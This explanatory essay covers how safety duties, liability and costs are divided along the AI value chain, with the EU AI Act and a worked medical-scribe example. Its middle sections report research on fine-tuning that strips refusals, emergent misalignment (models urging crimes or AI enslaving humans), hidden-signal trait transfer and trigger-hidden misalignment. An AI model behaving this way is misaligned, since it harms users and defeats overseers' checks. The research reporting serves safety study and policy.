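# Dividing safety duties, liability and costs among the companies that build and use AI models

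## The companies in the AI value chain and what there is to divide

Most AI products combine the work of several companies. One company trains a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. Other companies train that model further, build it into software, or use the software in a hospital, a bank or a shop. The AI value chain is the sequence of companies whose work goes into such a product, from the training of the model to its final use. Any of these companies can introduce a fault, and one company can sometimes catch a fault that arose at another. So someone has to decide which companies must do which safety work, which must compensate people who are harmed, and which must pay for prevention.

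Upstream means nearer to the training of the model, and downstream means nearer to its final use. The terms are relative, so a software maker can be downstream of a model company and upstream of a hospital. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart these links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for news about 36 large model companies and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026. Their map includes about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appear rarely. It is densest around the 36 companies they started from, and it misses private deals. The map has many loops, such as user data flowing back to model companies, so the "chain" is really a network.

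### The roles

The developer trains the foundation model. OpenAI is one, with its GPT models. Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are others.

A fine-tuner changes another company's model by training it further. Cursor, which makes coding software, did this to create its model Composer 2. According to *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), Cursor first continued training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on data heavy in code. It then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, in sessions that imitate real use of its product. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The paper also notes that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000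 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. A single developer can therefore have thousands of fine-tuners downstream.

An integrator builds a model into a product or system. For example, Ambience Healthcare (2025) sells software that records a doctor's consultation, drafts the medical note with suggested diagnosis and billing codes, and files it in the hospital's record system after the doctor signs it. An integrator may use more than one supplier. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a tool that looks for lung cancer in X-rays and uses a second company's voice recognition for doctors' spoken comments.

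A deployer uses the finished system in its own work or offers it to its customers. Cleveland Clinic, for example, deploys Ambience's scribe. The hospital group piloted AI documentation products in more than 80 specialties and subspecialties through 2024, then announced that it would offer Ambience's software to clinicians who see outpatients (Cleveland Clinic, 2025).

Other sources use these terms differently. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" only for the firm that adapts a model, and calls a business in Cleveland Clinic's position a "user".

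Many chains also include a host, a company such as Hugging Face or Amazon (through its Bedrock service) that stores models or runs them for others. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds the guardrails and company-specific knowledge. A host that runs models can monitor their use much as the maker of an application can, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Partnership on AI's write-up of a 2024 workshop.

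With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained model's parameters, and anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The developer then has little ability to monitor the model's use or withdraw it. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can do both. For example, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing customers cannot start new self-service fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, and a customer's fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the base model. Moonshot AI has no such technical control over Composer 2.

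One company may hold several roles. Ambience is a fine-tuner as well as an integrator, since it used OpenAI's tools to train a model that picks diagnosis codes. OpenAI develops models and also deploys them in ChatGPT. Ownership can also link companies. For example, NBC Miami lists the OpenAI Startup Fund among Ambience's investors. Roles can change too. In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company. Before the sale, Cursor and Grok's developer would have divided safety work by contract, but now a single group decides how to budget for it.

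### Duties, liability and safety costs

A safety duty is an obligation to act before harm occurs, for instance by testing a model or warning customers about its limits. Several companies can have duties to address the same danger. For example, to limit sexual images of real people made without their consent, Partnership on AI suggests that developers screen their training data, fine-tuners add content filters, hosts enforce rules against models tailored to making such images, and application makers build in detection and reporting.

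Liability is an obligation to compensate someone after harm has occurred. A company that breaches a duty may owe nothing if nobody was harmed. Under some laws, it can owe damages even if it took every reasonable precaution.

How much a victim can collect, and from whom, is a separate question from how the liable companies divide the loss among themselves. Suppose an AI scribe writes the wrong dose into a note, the clinician misses the error, and the patient suffers a loss of $1m. Where the law imposes joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, so the patient can sue the hospital alone and recover the full $1m. Once the hospital has paid, it can bring a claim against the other liable parties, known as a contribution claim. If a court puts the hospital's own share at 20 per cent, the hospital may recover $800,000 from the integrator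 and the developer, provided they can pay. Changing that percentage moves money between the companies but doesn't affect the patient's $1m.

Safety cost is the money spent to prevent harm through testing, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, and incident response. It does not include damages. Companies bear most of this cost whether or not anything goes wrong, so even a rule that settles liability perfectly could leave open who pays for the tests.

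The company under a duty does not always bear the cost of fulfilling it. Suppose a regulator required Ambience to make sure that no unread note entered a patient's record. Ambience could comply cheaply, with software that blocks filing until a clinician has opened the whole note and signed it. The hospital's staff would have to do the reading. Cleveland Clinic already tells its clinicians to read each AI-drafted note in full and correct it before signing. The group had 13.7 million outpatient encounters in 2023. If the scribe drafted notes for a tenth of that number each year, and each note took one minute to read, the checking would take clinicians about 22,800 hours a year. The hospital would therefore bear most of the cost of Ambience's duty. It might still come out ahead, because its clinicians would no longer write the notes themselves. It could also bargain for a lower licence fee to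 make up for the hours, which would shift some of the cost back to Ambience without changing the duty.

### A shared safety programme in invented figures

Rules for dividing safety costs are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same numbers. In the example used here, a developer, a fine-tuner that is also the integrator, and a hospital as deployer are considering a joint safety programme for a medical scribe. Chains like this exist. Fierce Healthcare's *Nvidia, Abridge collaborate to develop healthcare-specific AI model* reports that Abridge, which makes medical scribes, is working with Nvidia to train a clinical model based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, and HLTH (2026) reported that Northwestern Medicine was introducing Abridge's platform across its hospitals. The costs and revenues below are invented and do not describe any of these organisations.

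| Who takes part | Cost of one programme ($m) | Cost of separate programmes ($m) | Saving ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Developer and fine-tuner | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Developer and hospital | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Fine-tuner and hospital | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| All three | 9 | 13 | 4 |

The developer takes 90 per cent of the revenue the three earn from the product, the fine-tuner 6 per cent and the hospital 4 per cent.

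Stand-alone cost is what a party, or a group of parties, would pay to do the work without the others. The hospital's stand-alone cost is $3m, and that of the fine-tuner and the hospital as a pair is $5m. Separate programmes for all three would cost $13m against $9m for a joint one. The saving of $4m comes from work that more than one of them needs but that somebody has to do only once. One list of tasks that produces exactly the figures in the table is this:

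- $4m to test the base model and train it for safety, which only the developer needs;
- $1m to check the fine-tuner's own software, which only the fine-tuner needs;
- $1m to teach clinicians how to review notes, which only the hospital needs;
- $1m to retest the model's safeguards after fine-tuning, which the developer and the fine-tuner both need;
- $1m to assemble test consultations with correct notes, which the fine-tuner and the hospital both need;
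- $1m to run a system for reporting incidents, which all three need.

If the companies worked separately, they would pay for the retest twice, the test consultations twice and the reporting system three times, which is $4m of duplicated work. The developer and the hospital save only $1m as a pair because the reporting system is the only item on the list that they both need.

The tasks are made up, but overlaps like these are plausible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general argument that limiting an agent's capacity to produce prohibited content, or to reproduce sensitive training data, works more reliably in the model itself than through a separate safeguard for every downstream product. The reason for the retest is that a developer's earlier test results may no longer hold after fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets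 unintentionally weakened models' safety training.

Pooling also helps because each company starts with something the others lack. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a process in which the upstream company supplies the model and computing power, while the downstream company supplies specialist data and expertise. Knowledge of what can go wrong is also divided. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use them, while the businesses using the models know the uses but not the failure modes. A hospital working alone would have to spend money rediscovering weaknesses that the developer had already found.

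The example assumes full cooperation and known costs, so it doesn't show how much a real group would save. Reed and colleagues note that companies tend to keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, and the hospital saves nothing from a test result that the developer doesn't share. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar tension in the chain as a whole, where specialisation lowers the cost of development but spreading work over many companies blurs responsibility. Stand-alone costs are also partly guesswork, since nobody can observe the bill for a programme that a company never ran.

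A party's incremental cost is the amount it adds to the total when it joins all the others. The developer's incremental cost is $4m, because all three parties together pay $9m and the fine-tuner and the hospital would pay $5m without it. The fine-tuner and the hospital each have an incremental cost of $1m, because the other two parties would pay $8m without them.

Stand-alone and incremental costs limit what each company could reasonably accept. The hospital has no reason to pay more than $3m, since it could do its own work for that. If it paid less than $1m, the other two would have to pay more than $8m between them, and they would do better to leave it out. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuner should pay between $1m and $4m, and the developer between $4m and $6m. Charging every company its stand-alone cost would raise $13m, which is $4m too much, while charging only incremental costs would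 raise $6m, which is $3m too little. That $3m is the cost of the retest, the test consultations and the reporting system, all of which would remain if any one company left.

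## Control and knowledge as grounds for responsibility

The stand-alone and incremental costs allow many ways of splitting the $9m. They also provide no basis for deciding which company should have to prevent a harm or pay for it. Most arguments about that start from what each company knew and could have done.

### Four grounds for a duty

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases duties on four grounds:

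- Control: the more a company controls the design or running of a system, the more responsibility it has for preventing harm.
- Foreseeability: a duty belongs with the company that could reasonably have foreseen the harm and prevented it.
- Benefit: a company that profits from AI should bear a matching share of responsibility for its effects, as in the principle that the polluter pays.
- Capability: a duty belongs with a company that has the expertise, money and technical access to fulfil it.

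Control and capability are easy to confuse, but a company may have only one of them. A hospital controls whether its doctors use an AI scribe, but it can't retrain the model. A developer may have the researchers to repair a fault in an open-weight model but no way to fix the copies others have downloaded.

Reed and colleagues propose a slightly different list: contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity. It leaves out benefit, so high earnings from a product would not by themselves make a company responsible for a fault in it.

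The grounds support the same division of responsibility when each company's tasks are clearly separated. Teichmann's example is the accuracy of a high-risk system. The developer trains a reliable model and discloses its limits, the integrator tests it for the application, and the deployer monitors it in use. The grounds support different divisions when a developer publishes its model's weights. For example, the developer of the medical scribe's model might publish its weights and still earn 90 per cent of the revenue through licence fees.

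| Ground | Developer | Fine-tuner | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Training of the original model, but not its use after release | The altered model and the scribe software | Who uses the scribe and who checks its notes |
| Foreseeability | The model's general weaknesses | Effects of its own training data, if it tests for them | Errors that busy clinicians are likely to miss |
| Benefit | 90 per cent of revenue | 6 per cent | 4 per cent |
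| Capability | Large-scale testing and retraining | Testing and further training for medical use | Checking notes against patients' records |

A regulator would place nine-tenths of the burden on the developer if it looked only at benefit, and none if it looked only at control over the finished product. According to Teichmann, the EU's AI Act gives more weight to control in this case. It relaxes some duties for open-weight developers because they have given up direct control over use, and the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. Teichmann suggests settling doubtful cases by asking which company controls the relevant aspect of the model and has the capability to address the problem. That works when one company has both, but with open weights the developer often has more capability while the fine-tuner has the control.

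Deployers can face the opposite mismatch, where they are responsible for output they have little technical means of correcting. In May 2026 a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose website chatbot had credited its two managing directors with specialist titles they did not hold, as Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI*. According to ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing Mai 2026* (2026), the court held the clinic responsible even if the chatbot had received only correct data. The ruling is not final. A clinic probably can't repair a language model, but it chooses whether to let one answer patients' questions. A 2025 Californian law, AB 316, similarly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they may still present evidence about foreseeability and the fault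 of others (DLA Piper, 2026).

### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists who study accident law often replace the four grounds with a single comparison. The cheapest cost avoider is the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea, and with Jon Hirschoff turned it into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). The argument for charging that party has four premises:

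1. Accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.
2. A company that must pay for a harm will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the loss it expects.
3. Some companies can prevent a given harm more cheaply than others.
4. A court can identify the company best placed to weigh those costs, and to act on the result, more reliably than it can work out the right precaution itself.

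The loss should therefore fall on that company, which will choose the precaution for itself. The fourth premise distinguishes this approach from ordinary negligence. Calabresi and Hirschoff compare their test with the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss. A court applying the Hand test has to compare those two amounts itself, whereas under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test it only has to decide who was in the best position to compare them.

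Suppose wrong doses in the scribe's notes would cause an expected $2m of harm a year. The developer could prevent them for $1.5m by retraining the model, the fine-tuner for $0.5m by checking each dose against the recording, and the hospital for $0.8m by paying for a second reading. If the fine-tuner is liable, it spends $0.5m and the harm stops. Making the hospital liable would lead it to spend $0.8m, which is $0.3m more than necessary, unless it can pay the fine-tuner to do the checks instead. This calculation ignores how much each company benefits, so the fine-tuner would bear the whole cost while earning 6 per cent of the revenue, and would have to recover the money through its prices.

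Applied to AI, this reasoning has tended to favour making developers bear the loss. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites economic analyses in which developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can also help prevent it, but less so as models become more autonomous and as developers know more than operators do. This comparison between developers and operators is harder to apply when another company has fine-tuned the model, because the developer did not make the exact version that caused the harm.

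The economist Mario Rizzo rejects the fourth premise. According to a summary of Rizzo's argument in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, technological change and the ambiguity of foreseeability make the cheaper avoider too hard for courts to identify, so a simpler rule of strict liability would at least give certainty. The objection has some force for AI, where even specialists have revised their view of what fine-tuning does. But strict liability wouldn't remove the difficulty for a chain of companies, because a legislature would still have to decide which of them is strictly liable.

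### How ordinary fine-tuning affects safety training

The study of fine-tuning on harmless data that Williams and colleagues cite was one of several with similar results by 2024. It found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful answers on average after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of questions and answers (described in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*).

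Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, then tested how dependable the effect was. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of the same collections with no safety-related questions, and repeated each run five times with different random seeds. They put 440 unsafe requests to every resulting model. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the model fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The variation was greatest for Llama trained on Dolly, which fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions made it only slightly more harmful than before. New content in the data, which the fine-tuner chooses, therefore seems to cause most of the increase.

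A follow-up from the same institution, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), found a less uniform effect. The researchers trained four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and asked each 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average than before training. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about where they started, and a Qwen model that started with a high rate of harmful answers had improved.

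The follow-up also found that some models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and responded to dangerous questions the same way. The automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A company that fine-tunes a model could therefore run an automated test that looks reasonable and reach the wrong conclusion about its product.

The developer's design matters too. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of unsafe requests from single digits to as much as 87 per cent. The kind of recording that did the most damage depended on the model's encoder, the component that turns sound into numbers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises researchers' explanations for the loss of safety. Some concern the model, whose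 safety training may affect only the first words of an answer or a small part of the network, while others concern the data, such as its similarity to the material used in safety training.

Some methods preserve safety during fine-tuning, but their effect on performance depends on who applies them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested one such method and found that unconstrained fine-tuning gave the best scores on the intended task but severely reduced safety. A fine-tuner that protects safety may therefore have to accept a somewhat worse product, and that loss is part of its cost of avoidance. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service may do better. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), the service filters customers' data and uses a second model to teach refusals during training, which reduced harmful outputs and improved performance on customers' tasks. This approach requires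 the developer to run the training, so a developer can't impose it on people who download its weights.

Much of the safety work on open models falls to the organisations that reuse them, which have to decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model with incomplete information about how the supplier made it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch for models that someone has already fine-tuned, and takes its test cases from about 2,700 derivatives of four small open models.

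### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unexplained security flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending crimes or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers, while the newer GPT-4.1, once fine-tuned, gave them about 50 per cent of the time.

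The 20 per cent figure comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The questions are also very different from real use, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm.

A fine-tuner would have trouble foreseeing this from its data. Betley and colleagues found no similar misbehaviour after training on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. So the apparent intent behind the flaws seems to have mattered, not just the flaws themselves. Sometimes the data shows no visible sign of a problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate number sequences and removed any with sinister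 associations, such as 666. Training a model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

How badly a model reacts varies a great deal, even with identical data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind they calculated

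shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A model that misbehaved 20 per cent of the time before and 60 per cent after would score 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. On average across all the datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001, an order that model size did not explain.

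The results at the two ends of that range call for caution. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on it. Each combination had only one training run. But Llama's score was still almost four times Gemma-4's under the same procedure, a difference that is hard to attribute to the fine-tuner.

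Nadaf's experiments suggest that the developer may contribute to misalignment through patterns already present in the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf located a pattern of activity in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning, that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. This evidence comes from one model, but it is causal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds correlational support, finding that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

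Developers' safety training does not necessarily create the weakness, since Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a model without any. They also cite work in which models trained only to be helpful reacted more strongly than safety-trained ones, so safety training may reduce the danger without eliminating it.

### Harms that need two contributors

In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, the vulnerable models barely shifted after training on matched datasets with the same prompts but good answers, and the bad datasets barely affected Qwen3.8. Emergent misalignment thus needs both a susceptible model and a harmful change to it. No single company is the sole cause of such a harm, because it requires both the developer's model and the fine-tuner's data. Either company could therefore, in principle, have prevented it.

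Comparing their costs might still identify one company, but the answer can depend on how many products are counted. Suppose a developer could make its model resistant for $2m, while each of its 1,000 fine-tuners could make its own product safe for $10,000. In a lawsuit over one product, the fine-tuner is the cheapest avoider, at 1/200 of the developer's cost. But protecting all the products would cost the fine-tuners $10m in total and the developer only $2m, so a court that looked at one product at a time would choose the wrong company in every case.

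Sometimes the cheapest prevention involves both companies. Suppose the fine-tuner would have to spend $1m on tests to discover how its data affects the model. If the developer spent $100,000 to share its own test results, the fine-tuner would need to spend only $300,000, so together they could prevent the harm for $400,000. But if one company bears the whole loss, the other has no reason of its own to do its part. A contract could solve this where the companies know each other, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who most of its fine-tuners are.

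*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends joint liability if a developer and a deployer both shape a risk, as when a product keeps learning from its users. For an open model, the paper would place liability first on the company that adapts the model, but the developer would avoid liability only if it had disclosed enough about what went into the model. For emergent misalignment, enough disclosure might mean publishing how strongly the model reacts to standard bad datasets.

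Disclosure helps only if the fine-tuner can act on it, and the available remedies are imperfect. In Nadaf's experiment, the intervention that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Attempts to edit the finished model did not remove the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite other remedies that only reduce the misalignment, and some that hide it, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. A fine-tuner could instead choose a less susceptible model, which is probably the most practical use of published scores for now.

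There is little evidence yet of how often such failures injure anyone. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from downstream modifications, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. A court that had to separate the developer's contribution from the fine-tuner's would face the same difficulty.

### Control as a choice

Companies partly choose how much control they have. A developer can publish its model's weights or decline to monitor its customers. A fine-tuner can skip retesting, and a hospital can stop reviewing notes. If responsibility depended only on control, each of these choices would reduce the company's responsibility while making harm more likely.

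Publishing weights is the clearest case of a developer giving up control, because it loses most of its ability to monitor or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that nothing ensures that anyone tests models derived from the original before people use them. A test based only on control would excuse the developer from dealing with those derivatives because it had published the weights.

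Companies have financial reasons to structure their business around such a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. Fines can reach €35m or 7 per cent of global revenue, so companies have an incentive to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as many of its duties as possible. There is some precedent in ordinary software, where, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto users who lacked practical control. Developers have other reasons to publish weights, such as attracting users, so the existence of this incentive does not show that they do so to escape liability.

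The usual reply is to judge control before release, when the developer decides whether to publish, what to test and what to disclose. It can be held responsible for those decisions even if it controls nothing afterwards. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) applies this approach to catastrophic misuse, such as a deliberately caused pandemic. It proposes that developers who release weights should be liable for damage above a certain threshold, whoever causes it, and should have to carry insurance priced by the model's biological capabilities. Developers would then weigh the danger before giving up control. Knowledge can likewise be judged by what a company would have learned from reasonable tests, so that ignorance it could easily have avoided is no excuse.

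Taken too far, this reply would make a developer responsible for everything anyone does with its model. Teichmann warns that an overly narrow exception for open models could deter beneficial releases. Publishing weights also gives others some control. Williams and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuner with access to the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one working through a developer's service.

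A narrower version avoids much of this. The developer would answer for weaknesses it could reasonably have measured before release, and the fine-tuner for its choice of data and the tests it skipped. A developer that published its model's weights would still be responsible for those weaknesses, but not for every later change to the model. What counts as reasonable would change with the science. Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, so a developer that released a model in 2024 had no reason to test for it, whereas one releasing a model now can run a public benchmark.

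## Duties assigned by role in regulation

A company needs to know its duties before it sells or buys a product, and it can't easily work them out from general principles such as control or foreseeability. Legislators have therefore mostly assigned duties by role. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this in the most detail, with separate lists of duties for companies that supply models, companies that supply products and organisations that use those products.

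### Three roles in the AI Act

The Act has two kinds of provider, and the developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", or model provider for short. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if two things are true. Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under Article 53, the model provider must:

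- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises models;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds safety duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

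Developers that publish their weights under a free licence can skip both sets of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the exemption covers only models released without monetisation. A developer that published the scribe's model but charged licence fees would probably not qualify.

A system provider supplies a finished AI system under its own name, so it is usually the integrator. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring (listed in the Act's Annex III). Others are high-risk because they either are a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or help keep such a product safe (Annex I). A scribe that only drafts notes might fall outside both categories, while one that recommends doses could well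 be a medical device. If it were high-risk, its provider would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the data, write instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system would also have to pass a conformity assessment before sale.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital using a high-risk scribe must follow the instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the scribe is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider. The hospital therefore has to review the scribe's notes, and the company selling the scribe has to make that review possible.

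### How a downstream company becomes the provider

These roles are not fixed. The European Commission's *Article 25*, its online edition of the amended text, lists three ways in which a deployer or other company can become the provider of a high-risk system. A hospital could do it by:

- putting its own name on a high-risk scribe;
- substantially modifying the scribe, for instance by retraining it to recommend doses for children when the original assessment covered only adults;
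- giving an ordinary chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as deciding which emergency patients a doctor sees first.

Contracts can only partly change who holds the duties. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, companies may agree to allocate the duties differently after a rebranding, but the clause on substantial modification includes no such exception.

A hospital that became the provider would take on duties for a system it did not build, and it might not have the expertise to fulfil them. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original provider must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. In return, it no longer counts as the provider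 of that particular system.

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception could defeat the rule, because a provider can easily add such a sentence to its terms of service. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are stricter on a related question, whether a provider's own system is high-risk. There, a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote high-risk uses, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Applying the same approach to Article 25 would close most of the gap.

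Companies must also share information when none of them changes role. A company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. The fine-tuner in the scribe example could use this requirement to obtain the developer's test results. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model would therefore need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies it doesn't know about. A standard licence might serve as the agreement, but this is unclear from the article.

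If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, but an integrator puts the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the European Commission treats the integrator, instead of the developer, as the model provider.

### The compute test for fine-tuners

Article 25 is about systems, and the Act does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new *model*. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses computing power, or compute. A fine-tuner counts as a model provider if

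compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

When a fine-tuner can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

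6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that retrained the whole model on 100 million tokens of medical text would use 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. Because retraining doesn't change the number of parameters, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

The fallback can change whether a fine-tuner counts as a model provider. This model falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, so if it has no systemic-risk designation and the fine-tuner can't learn or estimate its original training compute, the threshold drops by a factor of 63, to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A fine-tuner that used 10²³ FLOP would then be a model provider, but it wouldn't be if it had the original figure. Developers could spare some of their customers these duties by publishing their models' training compute.

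A company might instead train the same model on 10 million tokens of compliant answers to dangerous requests until it stops refusing them. This would take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1/500,000 of the threshold, so the compute test would not make the company a model provider. The scenario is realistic, since Williams and colleagues cite research in which safety training could be undone cheaply with little loss of capability, and an experiment in which researchers did this covertly to GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

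The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still act if it decided that the change had significantly altered the model's systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ describes the test more rigidly, with fine-tuners becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that where a modification creates no new model, neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that the modification complies. The model's documentation could become wrong without anyone having a duty to correct it.

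A company can cross the threshold with a modification that barely changes how the model behaves. Training the model on 6 trillion more tokens of much the same kind of text, for example, would use about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough. The company could argue that the change was not significant. If that argument failed, its duties would be fairly light, because its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need only cover the modification. The duties would be much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the Commission would presume that the modified model did too, and the company would have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

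The EU's compute test works reasonably well for documentation, since a company that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it has usually added a lot of data that others may need to know about. But the test is a poor guide to how dangerous the modified model is. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and expects few modifications to qualify at present. More may qualify as companies spend more on fine-tuning. For example, Cursor would count as a model provider in the EU if it used more than a third as much compute to make Composer 2 as Moonshot AI had used to train Kimi K2.5.

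### What the 2026 amendments changed

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the duties of system providers and deployers but did not change the timetable for model providers.

| Date | Who is affected | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers | Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Model providers | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
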